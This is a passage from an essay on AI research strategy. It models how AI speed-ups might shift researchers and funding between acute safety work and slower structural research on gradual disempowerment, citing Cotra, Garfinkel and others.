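A speed-up of roughly twofold is what results if AI makes half of a structural researcher's work (collecting data, building models and writing code) 20 times faster and leaves the other half as slow as before. The work then takes 0.5/20 + 0.5 = 0.525 of the original time, which makes it about 1.9 times faster. If AI could speed up 80% of the work by the same factor, the overall speed-up would be 4.2. In both cases the slow part takes up most of the remaining time, so making the fast part even faster would help little.

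### When people would move to slow work

If the field gives emergencies strict priority, people can move to slow work only if demand for acute work grows by a smaller factor than responders' productivity. Suppose AI makes each of 900 responders 20 times as productive. If demand rises from 900 units to 6,000, 300 people can meet it and the other 600 are free to move. If demand rises to 18,000, all 900 have to stay, and any further rise would take people away from slow work. Such a rise is possible because AI would speed up attackers too.

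A funder who compares the value of different work might not move anyone either. If the value of work rises with the logarithm of output, as in the earlier model, the 20-fold speed-up doesn't change the best division of people. With A people doing acute work, its value becomes ln(20A) = ln(20) + ln(A), and ln(20) is the same however many people the funder assigns.

Other assumptions give very different answers. In each row below, the funder would have chosen the 900-to-100 division before AI arrived.

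| How value depends on output | Best division with AI | Slow output |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows with the square root of output | 989 acute, 11 slow | 22 |
| Value grows with the logarithm of output | 900 acute, 100 slow | 200 |
| Remaining harm is proportional to 1/output | 740 acute, 260 slow | 520 |

In the last row, AI soon removes most of the acute harm, so more people are useful elsewhere. In the first row, acute work stays valuable for longer, and a sensible funder puts people where AI makes them most productive. Research output on slow threats then falls below its original 100 units, even though each researcher working on them has become twice as fast.

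Cotra suggests that if AI becomes very good at mathematics, a foundation might shift its technical grants towards mathematical research, because the same money would buy far more progress there. That is reasonable within technical safety, but a foundation that applied the same rule to all its grants would move money away from the research that AI does worst.

Being harder to automate would not necessarily bring structural research more attention. OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. This makes sense within one project, because fast coding is useless if nobody can decide which experiment to run. But a company can repair a security flaw without any research on the state, so a shortage of political scientists does not hold up its work.

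People whose work AI takes over may also move to the most similar work available. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. The computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers quickly offset about 85% of the reduction by using more on other models. An alignment researcher with spare time would probably also look for another alignment problem before learning constitutional law. Moving 600 people to work on slow threats would therefore take grants, jobs and training specifically for that work.

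### Teaching AI the missing skills

In reply to her own worry, Cotra argues that AI would by definition be very good at AI research during crunch time, so companies could use it to make systems that are better at moral philosophy or biological defence. Doing so might not be worthwhile today, but it could be much cheaper then. Liang's forecasting system partly supports her argument, since he spent very little money making a general technology good at a specialised task.

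Liang had a scoring system, though, and structural research would first need one. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They could perhaps adapt this to study which rules keep weak players influential, but success in a game would be weak evidence about real governments.

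Much structural work may also need no new skills, because it consists of modelling and measurement. The list of projects includes finding indicators of human influence and building formal models of how property rights become unstable. Grundl's result suggests that AI could already do much of the statistical work. A few people who know which questions to ask might therefore produce far more than a group of that size normally would, with a speed-up closer to 4 than to 2.

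The person who compiled the list also thinks some of the work will have to wait, such as developing a theory of how a society and its members can keep each other on course, so that the state is neither too strong nor too weak. The compiler's best guess is that this needs help from aligned AI close to human ability, though an early attempt would do no harm. So even people who worry about gradual disempowerment favour deferring some work, mostly the hardest theory. The compiler also thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the other projects in 10 to 20 hours.

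### Problems that more research may not solve

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks some amount of technical work would probably be enough to make AI safe, even if the amount is very large. But he thinks avoiding some structural dangers might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and there may be obstacles that no amount of research, however fast, can overcome. He therefore finds it at least plausible that researchers should focus on sudden takeovers even if these are less likely than other dangers, although the idea makes him uncomfortable.

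If Garfinkel is right, the 1,400 units of slow output in the example are worth less than they appear, because even many good papers on a treaty do not make a country sign it. Moving 600 people into research could then be a mistake, since some of them might do more good by helping legislators write bills or by building support among voters and trade unions.

Structural work may differ less from technical work than Garfinkel suggests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a large volume of alignment research could leave a company confident but wrong, so more researchers may not be enough for technical work either. Some structural measures also need no new institutions. For instance, a government could publish how many of its decisions officials make without AI, and a statistics office could start collecting the figures next year.

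Garfinkel also thinks that the more gradually AI develops, the more structural dangers matter relative to alignment failures. He wants more work on which dangers people can do something about. That work would include comparing past attempts to build strong international institutions to find out why they succeeded or failed. AI could do much of the reading, and historians could check its conclusions against the records.
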